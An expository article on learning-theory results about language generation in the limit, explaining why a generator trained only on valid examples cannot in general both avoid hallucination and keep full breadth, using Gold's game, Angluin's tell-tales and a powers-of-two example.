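# Hallucination versus mode collapse in language generation: the impossibility results and what they imply for eliminating confabulation

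## What the theorems mean by hallucination, mode collapse and an unknown language

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text and then produces new text. Such programs sometimes produce fluent, plausible statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations or, less often, confabulations. Since 2024, theoretical computer scientists have asked whether any program design could eliminate them, even in principle. Their best-known result is that, for most classes of possible languages, a program that learns only from correct examples cannot both stop producing false statements and remain able to produce every true one. How much this matters for real systems depends on what the terms mean, and several have stricter meanings in the theorems than in ordinary talk about chatbots.

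Avoiding falsehood is easy if nothing else matters. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, mention a model that outputs nothing except the sentence "I am a language model". It never hallucinates, and it is useless. People want a system that can produce a wide range of true statements, and one that covers only a sliver of that range has failed in a different way. The name for this failure, mode collapse, comes from generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators in which one neural network makes pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones. The picture-making network often settled on a few kinds of output and repeated them with small variations. (The "modes" are the peaks of the data's distribution, roughly the main types of picture in the training set.)

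### Strings, candidates and support

The theorems represent a statement as a string, meaning one possible output. A language is a set of strings, and the target language K is the infinite set of valid ones. Any string outside K counts as false. K has to be infinite because otherwise a learner might see every valid string and have nothing new to produce.

The learner does not know K, but it has a candidate collection, which is a possibly infinite list of languages L_1, L_2, L_3 and so on that includes K. It can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but not whether the string belongs to K, because it does not know which candidate K is. Each candidate is a complete account of which statements are true, and the learner must work out the right account from examples alone, so "unknown language" here has little to do with unfamiliar grammar. A string the learner is shown as valid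 is a positive example, and one it is shown as invalid would be a negative example.

After training on a set S of examples, a generator amounts to a probability distribution over strings. Its support is the set of strings it gives a probability above zero. Kalavasis and colleagues define both failures in terms of the support. The generator hallucinates if its support contains any string outside the unknown language K. It has breadth if its support contains every string of K that is not in S, and it suffers from mode collapse if it doesn't. A generator that avoids both failures and produces only new strings must have a support that is exactly K without S.

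The definition of breadth comes from work on image generators that compares the true distribution P with the generator's distribution G using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum over all strings x of P(x) log(P(x)/G(x)). The sum is infinite if G gives probability zero to any string that P can produce, which is a failure of breadth. With P and G swapped, the sum is infinite if G gives positive probability to any string outside K, which is hallucination.

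Both definitions are strict. An image generator with mode collapse has typically lost most of the variety in its data, but here missing a single string from the language counts as mode collapse. The definitions also ignore how often a generator produces each string, so one that outputs a falsehood once in a billion attempts counts as hallucinating, just like one that does so every time. Most language models compute the next word with a function that never gives any word a probability of exactly zero. Under these definitions, such a model has full breadth and also hallucinates, however rarely it errs, unless its operators cut off the least likely words.

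Researchers also disagree about which falsehoods count as hallucinations. In a footnote, Kalavasis and colleagues exclude wrong facts that stem from errors in the training data, such as "The Earth is flat", and miscalculations such as "1+1 = 3". They define a hallucination as plausible but false text of unclear origin, such as a wrong birth date for Barack Obama. Their formal model excludes only the first kind of error. Copied errors cannot arise in it because all its training examples are correct, but its definition counts any string outside K as a hallucination, whether it is a miscalculation or an invented date.

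Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, whose work Kalavasis and colleagues discuss, define hallucination more broadly, as any failure to identify a target function, so wrong arithmetic counts as well as wrong dates. They also allow uncountably many possible functions, which makes impossibility much easier to prove. Everyday usage is looser still and covers almost any false statement from a chatbot, copied or not. Neurologists use "confabulation" for false memories that patients report in good faith, and some researchers prefer it to "hallucination" because a language model perceives nothing and so cannot hallucinate in the medical sense. Others use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone repeats the question. In the theorems, a false statement is a string outside K, so these differences have no effect and "hallucination" and "confabulation" can serve as synonyms.

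### Gold's game and Angluin's tell-tales

The theorems build on a learning game that Mark Gold devised in 1967, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) restate in *Language Generation in the Limit*. An adversary secretly picks a target language K from the candidate collection. It then lists only strings of K, one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every string of K appears at some finite step. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is K, but is never told whether the guess is right. The learner succeeds if, after some finite step, all its guesses are correct. A collection is identifiable in the limit if a single learner succeeds for every target in it and every allowed listing.

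A learner that succeeds "in the limit" makes only finitely many mistakes, but there is no bound on when the last one occurs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with two candidate languages, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner can guess "even length" until an odd-length string appears, then switch permanently to "all strings". This works for either target, but no fixed number of examples is always enough, because the adversary can hold back the first odd-length string for as long as it likes. If the target is the even-length strings, the learner is right from the start but never gets confirmation.

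That learner starts with the smaller language because it can recover from a guess that is too small. If a guess leaves out a valid string, the adversary must eventually list that string, which refutes the guess. But a guess that contains all of K plus other strings fits every example the learner will ever see, so the examples can never refute it. Learning theorists call this mistake overgeneralization. A learner with only positive examples must therefore favor small languages, and the difficulty is knowing when to move up to a larger one.

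In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages can be identified in the limit. Her condition requires every language L in the collection to have a tell-tale: a finite set T of strings from L such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L. Once all of T has appeared among the examples, the learner can name L without risking that the true language is a smaller one inside it. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) likens the tell-tale to a "finger-print". This slightly overstates how distinctive T is, since larger candidates may also contain it, but if one of those is the true language, an example outside L will eventually appear.

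Suppose the learner can compute a tell-tale for each candidate. It names the first candidate on the list that contains every example so far and whose whole tell-tale has appeared. Now let L be any candidate listed before K.

- If L lacks some string of K, that string turns up sooner or later and eliminates L.
- If L contains K and more besides, the tell-tale of L cannot lie wholly inside K, because K would then be just the kind of smaller candidate that the condition forbids. So the tell-tale never appears in full, and the learner never names L.

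Only finitely many candidates stand before K, so after some step the learner names K and stays with it.

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the tell-tale condition. The stronger form requires a procedure that can list the members of each language's tell-tale, and it is necessary and sufficient for identification. The weaker form requires only that each language have a tell-tale, and it is necessary but not sufficient. A collection is therefore not identifiable if any language in it has no tell-tale.

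### The powers-of-two collection

For example, let the strings be the positive integers. For each i, let L_i contain the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, …) and the numbers from 1 to i. So L_5 is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 16, 32, …}, and L_6 is the same set with 6 added. The collection of languages consists of every L_i and the set N of all positive integers. Some languages appear twice, such as L_3 and L_4, which are the same set, but this doesn't affect the example.

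Each number stands for a statement, and each language for a hypothesis about which statements are true. The statements for powers of two are true under every hypothesis. Whether any other statement is true depends on the hypothesis. For example, statement 7 is true under L_7 and all higher-numbered languages, but false under the lower-numbered ones. Under N, every statement is true.

This is a variant of a collection that Gold used, a chain of ever larger finite languages together with their infinite union. The powers of two make every language infinite. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) use a sparser version, in which the opening run of numbers can end only at 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. They are interested in how small each L_i is compared with N. For example, L_100 contains only 113 of the first million integers.

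Every L_i has a tell-tale, the numbers from 1 to i. Every candidate contains all the powers of two, so any candidate that also contains the numbers from 1 to i contains all of L_i and cannot be a proper subset of it.

N has no tell-tale. Take any finite set T of positive integers and let m be its largest member. L_m contains every integer from 1 to m, so it contains T. But L_m is a proper subset of N, since it lacks every number above m that is not a power of two. No finite set can therefore be a tell-tale for N, so Angluin's condition fails and the collection is not identifiable.

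To win, the adversary first lists the powers of two, as if the target were L_1. The learner must eventually name L_1, because otherwise the adversary could continue forever and the learner would fail on L_1. Once the learner names L_1, the adversary lists 3 and then further powers of two, as if the target were L_3. When the learner names L_3, the adversary lists 5, then later 6, then 7, waiting each time for the learner to name the new language. If the learner never names one of these languages, it fails on that language. Otherwise, the adversary ends up listing every positive integer, so the target was N all along, and the learner has named a wrong language infinitely often.

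Identification fails in this example only because the collection includes N. Without N, the learner could find the largest example so far that is not a power of two, call it m, and guess L_m (or L_1 if there is no such example). For any target L_i, the guess would be correct after finitely many steps and never change again. With N in the collection, no method works for every target. Gold showed that identification also fails outside toy examples, even for the regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

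The same collection illustrates both hallucination and mode collapse. Suppose the target is L_1000 and the learner has seen all the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and many powers of two. The number 1,001 is consistent with everything it has seen, because L_1001 and N both contain it, but it is not in L_1000. When Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare their model with hallucination, they have in mind this sort of string, which belongs to some candidate that fits the evidence but not to the target. This is a reasonable definition of a "plausible falsehood". A generator that outputs only unseen powers of two avoids such falsehoods whichever language is the target, and it never runs out of new strings. If the target is N, however, it misses almost everything, which is a mathematical analogue of mode collapse in a model that outputs only "I am a language model".

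### What the model leaves out

In Gold's game, every string the adversary lists is valid, and every valid string eventually appears. Real training text contains falsehoods and omits most truths. This difference does not weaken the negative results, because a learner that fails on perfect data would also fail under any looser rules that still permit perfect data. It matters a good deal for the positive results, and Ganju and colleagues list several later papers in which the adversary can omit strings or include invalid ones.

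The game also contains no probabilities. One objection is that the internet is not an adversary, and that language models succeed by exploiting statistical regularities in text. In the main setting of Kalavasis and colleagues, the examples are therefore independent random draws from a fixed distribution whose support is K. This does not make identification any easier. Building on a 1988 theorem of Angluin, they show that if a collection is not identifiable in Gold's game, then for every learner there is some target and some distribution on which, with probability at least one third, the learner names a wrong language infinitely often. This answers only part of the objection, because the bad distribution depends on the learner, and the distribution of real text could still be unusually favorable.

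Two further simplifications bear on confabulation in practice. Every string is permanently either true or false, and the generator must produce a string at every step, so it cannot decline. The basic game also leaves out the user's question, though Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their model to prompts.

Finally, the model sets no limit on computation. The learner may take as long as it likes over each guess, and the adversary's strategy still works because the learner lacks information. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) conclude in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that impossibility results of this kind hold for every architecture, while positive results describe only what is achievable in principle. A larger network would not make the powers-of-two collection identifiable. But a language model only has to produce strings from K, without identifying it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan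 proved that this is possible in the limit for every countable collection of infinite languages, including those that no learner can identify.

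## How a generator can stop making errors, and why its output narrows

In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task in Gold's game but kept its other rules. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string instead of naming a language. It succeeds if, from some finite step on, every output is a valid string that the adversary has not yet listed. They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages, every target in the collection and every order of listing.

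A collection is countable if its members fit on a numbered list. This is a mild condition, since every language a computer program can recognise has a finite description, and all finite descriptions fit on such a list. Without it, generation can fail. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, divide the strings into blocks of one, two, three and so on, and let each candidate omit at most one string from each block. Every block eventually runs out, so the generator must keep moving to new blocks, and its output in each new block may be the one invalid string. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives an exact condition for generation that also covers uncountable collections.

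The proof for countable collections is short. Its abstract form takes about 330 lines in *GenLimitLib*, a library of computer-checked proofs (Li and Zhang, 2026).

### Two simpler strategies that fail

A generator can fail by overgeneralizing if it always generates from the first candidate on the list that fits all the examples so far. If N comes first on the powers-of-two list, for example, the generator treats every integer as valid forever, even if the target is L_5.

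A more cautious strategy is to output only strings that belong to every candidate still consistent with the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this set the closure of the examples. Any string in it is valid whichever candidate is the target. The strategy works for the powers-of-two collection, where every candidate contains all the powers of two, but in other collections the closure may contain no strings beyond the examples themselves.

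In their example, each language consists of an arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11, 14 and so on, plus any finite set of extra integers. The examples so far might all be extras, and the progression might begin beyond any number the generator considers, so no unseen number is certain to be valid. The generator can still eventually succeed by guessing. It takes the two largest examples, say 20 and 23, and continues the pattern with 26. Once the adversary has listed all the extras and gone far enough along the progression, the two largest examples always come from the progression, so every guess is valid. The generator therefore has to output strings that its evidence does not guarantee, and its guesses must eventually stop being wrong. The general algorithm does this for every countable collection of languages.

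### Critical languages

A candidate is critical, in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's terms, if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. At step t, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the first t candidates on the list.
2. It discards any candidate that lacks one of the examples.
3. It finds the critical candidates among those that remain.
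4. It outputs the first unseen string, in some fixed order, from the last critical candidate.

If none of the first t candidates fits the examples, the generator outputs an arbitrary string. A small modification makes it also skip strings it has already output.

The target K eventually becomes critical and stays critical because, as in identification, the examples eliminate every earlier candidate that lacks a string of K. The earlier candidates that remain all contain K.

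A critical candidate must be a subset of every earlier candidate that fits the examples. K fits the examples, so any critical candidate that comes after K is a subset of K. Once K is critical and the algorithm has reached K's place on the list, the last critical candidate is therefore either K or a subset of K, and every string in it is valid. The algorithm never has to work out which critical candidate is K, so it avoids the obstacle that makes identification impossible.

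Step 3 requires checking whether one infinite language is a subset of another, which a computer cannot always do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore give a second version that compares candidates only on the first m strings and raises m until it finds something to output. As m grows, a candidate that seemed critical may prove to contain a string that an earlier candidate lacks, and the algorithm then returns to an earlier one. This can happen at most t − 1 times in step t, so the search always ends. Once the target is critical, the algorithm never rejects it this way, so the guarantee still holds.

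### The algorithm on the powers-of-two collection

Suppose the list is N, L_2, L_3, L_4 and so on, leaving out L_1 because it is the same set as L_2. The generator never repeats itself, and always picks the smallest number available. If the target is L_5, which contains 1 to 5 and the powers of two, and the adversary begins with 5, 3, 4, 1, 2, the first five steps are:

| Step | New example | Last critical candidate | Output | In L_5? |
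|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | N | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | N | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | N | 6 | no |
| 4 | 1 | N | 7 | no |
| 5 | 2 | L_5 | 8 | yes |

At steps 3 and 4 the algorithm has not yet reached L_5 on its list, so it generates from N and makes two errors. From step 5 on, L_5 is the last critical candidate, so the generator makes no more errors. L_6 also fits the examples, but it is not critical because it is not a subset of L_5.

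Now suppose the target is N and the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t the examples are 1 to t. L_t contains them all and is a subset of N. Any other L_i the algorithm has reached either lacks an example or equals L_t. So from step 2 on the generator uses L_t, in which every unseen number is a power of two. Its outputs are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, reaching 1,048,576 at step 20.

All these outputs are valid, so the generator never makes an error. But only 10 of the first 1,000 integers are powers of two, and only 20 of the first million, so the share of the target that the generator covers shrinks towards zero. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) makes the same point with a run of this kind, in which the output at step t is 2^t.

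This is mode collapse, and it happens because the generator avoids any output that could be an error. For instance, when the adversary lists 7, the generator moves to L_7, the smallest candidate that contains 7, and still won't output 9. However many consecutive integers the adversary lists, the generator never generalizes to the next one, because some candidate that fits the evidence excludes it. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) describes the algorithm as seeking out increasingly "thin" subsets of the target.

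How far the output narrows can depend on incidental details of the candidate list. If L_1 goes back on the list after N, every later candidate moves down one place, and the algorithm usually reaches L_t one step too late. It then generates from N in most steps and outputs most of the integers. The adversary can bring back the collapse by listing the number 1 twice at the start, which gives the algorithm the extra step it needs.

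Kleinberg and Mullainathan recognised that their method gives up breadth, but left open whether every method that stops making errors must do so. The answer depends on how much breadth is required. Later algorithms always cover at least a fixed share of the target, but Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showed that, for most collections, no method that stops making errors can achieve full breadth.

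### Random examples

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that when the examples are random instead of listed by an adversary, the same algorithm's error probability falls exponentially, to at most C·e^(−cn) after n examples, where C and c are positive constants. They also proved that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate, except for trivial collections in which one example is enough.

The proof uses the argument about critical languages. One string of K that an earlier candidate lacks is enough to eliminate it, so a finite set of decisive strings eliminates every earlier candidate that does not contain all of K. Once the sample contains all the decisive strings and is large enough for the algorithm to have reached K on the list, the output is always valid. If a decisive string has probability p, the chance that n random draws miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). Adding these chances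 over all the decisive strings gives the exponential bound.

The constants in the bound depend on the unknown distribution. The amount of data needed depends mainly on how often the rarest decisive string appears. If it makes up one in a million of the training examples, a training set needs about 4.6 million examples to have a 99% chance of including it. If it makes up one in a billion, the number is about 4.6 billion. Someone who knows neither the target nor the distribution cannot tell which case applies, so the theorem does not establish how much data would be enough for a real model.

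### Prompts

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's extension to prompts, the adversary supplies a prompt along with each example, and the generator must output a new valid string that begins with the prompt. They first assume every prompt is robust, meaning it has arbitrarily long valid continuations in every candidate language. The algorithm then needs only one change, which is to keep searching the last critical candidate until it finds an unseen string that begins with the prompt. Eventually all its answers are valid, even to prompts unlike any of the examples.

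A weaker assumption is that each prompt has at least one valid, unseen continuation in the target language. The generator must then also be able to tell which candidate languages contain any continuation of the prompt. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation still succeeds if the algorithm can check whether a candidate is a subset of a given regular language. Computers can do this for context-free languages, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. Both assumptions rule out questions with no valid answer, such as those with a false premise.

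Prompts also remove a guarantee. Without them, a generator facing a finite collection of candidate languages can always be right after some fixed number of distinct examples. With prompts, there may be no such number even for two candidates. Suppose that both languages contain every string beginning with "a", but one contains only the odd-length strings beginning with "b" and the other only the even-length ones. The adversary can show any number of strings beginning with "a" and then give the prompt "b". The examples do not distinguish the two languages, so the generator's completion could be wrong whether its length is odd or even. Similarly, a model could have a vast amount of training data and still be guessing about a subject that the data has not covered.

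### Why the generator cannot tell when its errors have stopped

Like the learner in Gold's game, the generator never gets confirmation that it has made its last error. Kleinberg and Mullainathan write that the algorithm "can not be sure when it has reached this point". When the generator outputs 8 in the run above, the examples don't show that 6 and 7 were errors, because both would be valid if the target were N. The time of the last error can depend on both the target and the order of the examples. Charikar and Pabbaraju give an algorithm that makes this time depend only on the target, but the target is still unknown.

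Li and colleagues give an extreme case in which the candidates are all the languages that omit only finitely many strings. This collection is countable, so the algorithm eventually stops making errors. But suppose that after a million steps the adversary has listed none of the algorithm's outputs. The examples then fit both the language that omits exactly those outputs, which would make them all false, and the language that contains every string, which would make them all true.

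A long run without errors doesn't guarantee that a generator has stopped making them either, as Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) show in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*. Suppose two languages share exactly a million strings. While the adversary lists the shared strings, the generator can safely output ones that haven't been listed yet. Once all of them have been listed, the generator must output a string that belongs to only one of the languages, and the adversary can make the other language the target. The generator then makes its first and only error, after a million correct steps.

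The total number of errors in this example is small, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a generator can keep it small for every finite collection. Their algorithm gives each candidate a weight and outputs the string for which the candidates containing it have the most combined weight. When a candidate fits the new example but lacks the string the generator just produced, its weight doubles. The target's weight therefore doubles with every error, while the total weight never exceeds its starting value. With 1,000 candidates, the generator makes at most nine errors, although the ninth may come very late.

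For a finite collection, the generator could in principle rule out errors by waiting until it had seen enough examples. The number it needs depends on the size of the largest finite set of strings that some group of candidates has in common. Arenas, Barceló, Cofré and colleagues proved in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (2025) that no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples for every pair of infinite context-free languages. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given program eventually halts, which is impossible. For regular languages the number is computable, but it can grow as an exponential of an exponential. For some collections of eight languages, it exceeds 2^256, or about 10^77.

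A developer's claim that a model has stopped hallucinating could be true, but training on valid text alone cannot confirm it. A fact-checker can help by supplying information that is unavailable in the game. If the checker finds no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen outputs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate for outputs of that kind is below about 0.1%. This guarantee is useful but weaker than "no hallucinations". It also does not measure breadth, so a generator that outputs only powers of two would pass the same test.

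## Why full breadth and no errors cannot be combined

In a November 2024 paper that appeared at the 2025 ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, Kalavasis and colleagues answered the question that Kleinberg and Mullainathan had left open. They proved that if a collection is not identifiable in the limit, no generator in a very broad class, which includes present language models, can stop making errors and still have full breadth. By the end of 2024, they and a second group had extended the result to all generators.

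### The two goals as limits

In the main version of the theorem, the generator trains on n random examples. Let S be the set of these examples, K∖S the valid strings it has not seen, and supp(G_n) its support after training. Kalavasis and colleagues turn the two goals into limits:

- The generator is consistent if the probability that supp(G_n) lies wholly inside K∖S tends to 1 as n grows, for every target in the collection and every distribution with that target as its support.
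- It has breadth if, under the same conditions, the probability that supp(G_n) contains all of K∖S tends to 1.

A generator meets both goals at rate R if the probability that its support differs from K∖S is at most C·R(cn). Here R is a function that shrinks to zero, whether exponentially or as slowly as 1/log log n, and the constants C and c may depend on the target and the distribution. For a non-identifiable collection, the theorem rules out every such rate, although consistency alone is possible at an exponential rate for every countable collection.

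The impossibility does not depend on banning the generator from repeating training examples, because a generator that never repeats them can be converted into one that does, and vice versa. Outputting a random training example half the time adds repeats, and rerunning the generator until it outputs something new removes them.

The theorem does have one real condition. There must be a program that can check whether any given string is in the generator's support.

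### A perfect generator would identify the language

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some generator achieves full breadth with no errors on a non-identifiable collection, and a program can decide whether any given string is in the generator's support. Kalavasis and colleagues combine the generator and the program into a learner that wins Gold's game on that collection, which is impossible because the collection is non-identifiable.

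They rely on another of Gold's results, that a learner can identify the target K in any countable collection if it sees every string correctly labeled as valid or invalid. The learner can do this by naming the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate listed before K disagrees with K about some string, and the label of that string rules that candidate out.

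In the ordinary game the learner gets no labels, but it can make its own. At step t it does the following:

1. It trains the generator from scratch on the examples so far.
2. It takes the first t strings in some fixed order. It labels a string valid if the string is in the generator's support or among the examples, and invalid otherwise.
3. It names the first candidate that agrees with all t labels.

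After some finite step, the generator's support is exactly the unseen part of K, so every label is correct. Earlier labels may have been wrong, but the learner relabels every string at each step, so those errors don't persist. Once t is large enough to cover the strings that separate K from the candidates listed before it, the learner outputs K at every later step. It would therefore identify every target in a collection that is not identifiable, so no such generator can exist.

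In the powers-of-two collection, suppose the target is L_5 and the learner has seen the numbers 1 to 5. N also fits these examples, and no later example will rule it out. The learner checks whether 6 is in the generator's support. If the generator makes no errors, 6 is absent, and the learner can discard N. If the target were N, full breadth would require 6 to be present, and the learner could discard L_5. The learner can therefore use the support of a generator with full breadth and no errors to find out which numbers are outside the target, which the examples alone do not show.

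The generator's outputs would not be enough to identify K. They are all strings of K, so they only give the learner more positive examples. If 6 has not appeared in a million outputs, it may be invalid or just rare. Kalavasis and colleagues consider whether it helps that the generator draws its outputs from a fixed distribution, rather than adapting them to confuse the learner, and that this distribution may be simple enough for a computer to calculate. They show that this is still not enough, partly because of Angluin's 1988 result that random examples make identification no easier.

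The proof only requires checking one string at a time. Testing whether the generator's whole support fits inside a given candidate would be much stronger and far more demanding. With that test, the learner could go down the list of critical languages and name the last one that contains the support. But the test compares infinite sets, and it is unclear when a program could carry it out.

### Why language models meet the condition

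The membership oracle problem, as Kalavasis and colleagues call it, is to decide whether a generator can output a given string. For some generators, no algorithm can solve it. One such generator picks a computer program and a number of steps at random, runs the program for that many steps, and outputs the program's text if it has halted. The generator can output exactly those programs that eventually halt, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is one of them.

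Language models are much easier to check because they generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and selects one, stopping when it selects a special end marker. We can test whether the model can produce a particular text by feeding in the tokens one by one and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each next token and to the end marker. The text is in the support if the product is above zero.

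The same check works when operators restrict which tokens the model can pick. Top-k sampling, for example, limits it to the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling limits it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

The theorem covers any token-by-token generator, which means any procedure that always finishes computing its next token. The procedure may use randomness, keep notes, run code or call other models. Because it halts whatever its random bits are, it can read only a limited number of them before producing a token. A checker can therefore try every combination of bits to see whether any produces a given token. The text being checked has a fixed length, so the checker finishes even if the generator could go on writing forever.

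This check could take longer than the age of the universe for a large model with much internal randomness. The theorem requires only that a check exists, not that developers or users can run it.

### From an adversary to random examples

The learner above contradicts the impossibility of identification in Gold's game, where an adversary chooses the examples. Kalavasis and colleagues also had to show that identification fails at every rate when the examples are random, because random data can make a task easier. In ordinary classification, where a learner sorts items into two classes, some tasks that are hopeless against an adversary become feasible with random data. One such task is finding the boundary between the two classes on a number line. An adversary can force endless errors by choosing each new point according to the learner's earlier guesses, but random points soon narrow down where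 the boundary can be.

The argument starts from the result that, for some target and distribution, a learner has at least a one-third chance of naming a wrong language infinitely often. This result alone is too weak, because a learner can make infinitely many errors even as its probability of error shrinks to zero. Suppose a learner errs at step n with probability 1/n, independently of its other errors. It succeeds at rate 1/n, but because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, it almost certainly makes infinitely many errors.

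Boosting, which turns a mediocre learner into a very good one, closes this gap. If, for every target and distribution, some learner's error probability eventually stays below a level less than one half, such as 40%, we can split the n examples into batches of about log n, run the learner on each batch, and take a majority vote. A million examples would make about 71,000 batches of 14. As n grows, the batches become large enough for the learner to be right on each one more often than wrong. The probability that the majority is wrong then falls roughly as e^(−cn/log n), where c is a positive constant.

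The sum of these probabilities over all n is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the voting learner almost surely makes only finitely many errors. This contradicts the one-third result, so the assumed learner cannot exist.

(One complication is that a language may appear on the list more than once, as L_3 and L_4 do, which could split the vote. The learner therefore replaces each language named by a batch with the first candidate on the list that agrees with it on the first n strings.)

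This conclusion is stronger than the one-third result. Every learner has some target and distribution for which its error probability keeps returning to at least one half, or arbitrarily close to it, however large n becomes. Once n is large enough, the learner built from a generator can err only when the generator's support is wrong. The same bound therefore applies to the probability that the support is wrong, so for some target and distribution, more data never makes the support reliably correct.

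### A direct proof on the powers-of-two collection

For a specific collection, a shorter proof works without the membership condition. Let the generator be any rule that turns the examples so far into a set of strings it can output, called its support. The adversary plays much as it did against the learner in Gold's game, but waits for a particular support instead of a guess. It lists the powers of two in order until the support is exactly the unseen powers of two, then lists 3 and continues with the powers of two from where it stopped. Because 3 has been listed, the unseen part of L_3 is again just the unseen powers of two. The adversary waits for the support to match this set once more, then lists 5, and so on. In every round it lists at least one further power of two.

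| Round | New number | Target that the listing fits | Numbers missing from the matching support that are valid under N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | L_1 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, … |
| 2 | 3 | L_3 | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, … |
| 3 | 5 | L_5 | 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, … |
| 4 | 6 | L_6 | 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, … |

Suppose some round never ends. The adversary then lists powers of two forever, which completes a valid listing of that round's L_i. The generator's support never again matches the unseen part of L_i, so the generator fails on that target.

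Now suppose that every round ends. In each round after the first, the adversary lists one new number that is not a power of two, and it eventually lists every power of two as well. It therefore lists all the positive integers, so the target is N. But at the end of every round, the generator's support contains only powers of two, so it lacks infinitely many valid numbers. Because there are infinitely many rounds, the generator never settles into full breadth on N.

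Two simple generators illustrate the dilemma. The first always has the unseen powers of two as its support. It fails on N but eventually meets both goals for every L_i, because each L_i contains only finitely many other numbers and the adversary must list them all at some point. The second has every unseen positive integer as its support, so it is perfect on N but hallucinates forever on every L_i. The proof shows that no rule can use the examples to choose between these generators and be right for every target.

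### Extending the result to every generator

Kalavasis and colleagues had asked whether their theorem also holds for generators whose support no program can check. Charikar and Pabbaraju showed that it does. They used a collection containing the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all integers from that one upwards. Their adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's support matches the set of integers from 0 upwards. It then does the same starting from −1, then from −2, and so eventually lists every integer. The proof also rules out randomized algorithms that need to succeed at each late step only with a probability above one half, and it applies to a weaker form of breadth that allows finitely many errors.

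The other example is the collection containing the set of all integers and every set that omits exactly one integer. A finite sample can't rule out a missing integer, so this collection isn't identifiable either. The weaker form of breadth is achievable here, but still no generator can achieve full breadth without errors.

At that point, one theorem covered all non-identifiable collections but only generators with a checkable support, while the other results covered all generators but only particular collections. Charikar and Pabbaraju then proved that no generator can achieve full breadth without errors if some language in the collection lacks a tell-tale. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas derived the same result in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) from a more general principle, which they call uniqueness. A property satisfies uniqueness if no generator can have it for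 two different languages at the same time. Full breadth without errors is one such property, because two different languages that both contain the examples have different unseen parts, and the generator's support can equal only one of them.

The proof follows the same pattern as for the powers-of-two collection. Take a language L* that has no tell-tale, such as N. For any finite set of examples the adversary has listed from L*, some smaller candidate contains them all. The adversary lists strings from this smaller candidate until the generator has the property for it, and so lacks the property for L*. The adversary then adds strings of L* that it had skipped and moves on to another candidate. Either the generator fails on one of the smaller candidates, or it fails on L* infinitely often. The argument holds even for generators that no computer could run, and the paper sketches how to extend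 it to random examples.

This result does not cover a few non-identifiable collections, where every language has a tell-tale but no program can list the tell-tales. The original theorem still rules out token-by-token generators for these collections.

### When both goals are possible

If a collection is identifiable, a generator can achieve full breadth without errors. In the method of Kalavasis and colleagues, the generator runs an identification algorithm and draws strings from the language the algorithm currently selects. It picks a random position in the fixed order of all strings, outputs the string there if it belongs to the selected language, and otherwise picks again. Every string in that language then has some chance of appearing, and no other string can appear. This works for collections such as the powers-of-two collection without N, which a learner can identify. With random examples,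 the probability of failure can fall almost exponentially in the number of examples n, at a rate such as e^(−n/log n).

A designer may not know whether a collection is identifiable, and Kalavasis and colleagues know of no way to test this without very strong tools. They show that the designer does not need to know, provided the generator can check whether one candidate language is a subset of another. The generator can then use Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, modified to draw from the whole of the last critical language. This version achieves full breadth if the collection is identifiable and still stops making errors if it is not.

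Finite collections are always identifiable, and so are Angluin's pattern languages, whose strings are formed by filling the gaps in a fixed template. Another case bears on factual statements. Suppose that every statement has a negation and that each candidate language contains exactly one of the two. Then no candidate can be a proper subset of another, because the larger one would contain both a statement the smaller one lacks and that statement's negation, which the smaller one must contain. The empty set is therefore a tell-tale for every candidate, so the collection is identifiable and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply.

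The obstacle arises when one account of the truth contains everything in another and more, and no finite set of examples can rule out all the smaller accounts. It does not come from the number or complexity of facts. Text that stated every truth and denied every falsehood would remove the obstacle, but real text is very far from complete. For example, people write that Paris is the capital of France, but they seldom write that Lyon is not.

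### Worst cases, infinite time and tiny probabilities

The theorem is a worst-case result. Both the target that defeats a generator and the bad distribution depend on how the generator works, so the theorem does not imply that a particular language model must fail on the actual world. A generator might succeed by luck, as the one that outputs only powers of two does when the target is L_1000. But no developer can guarantee that a training method using only valid examples will reach both goals for every possible target, unless there are grounds for narrowing the possibilities to an identifiable collection. Those grounds must come from something other than the examples.

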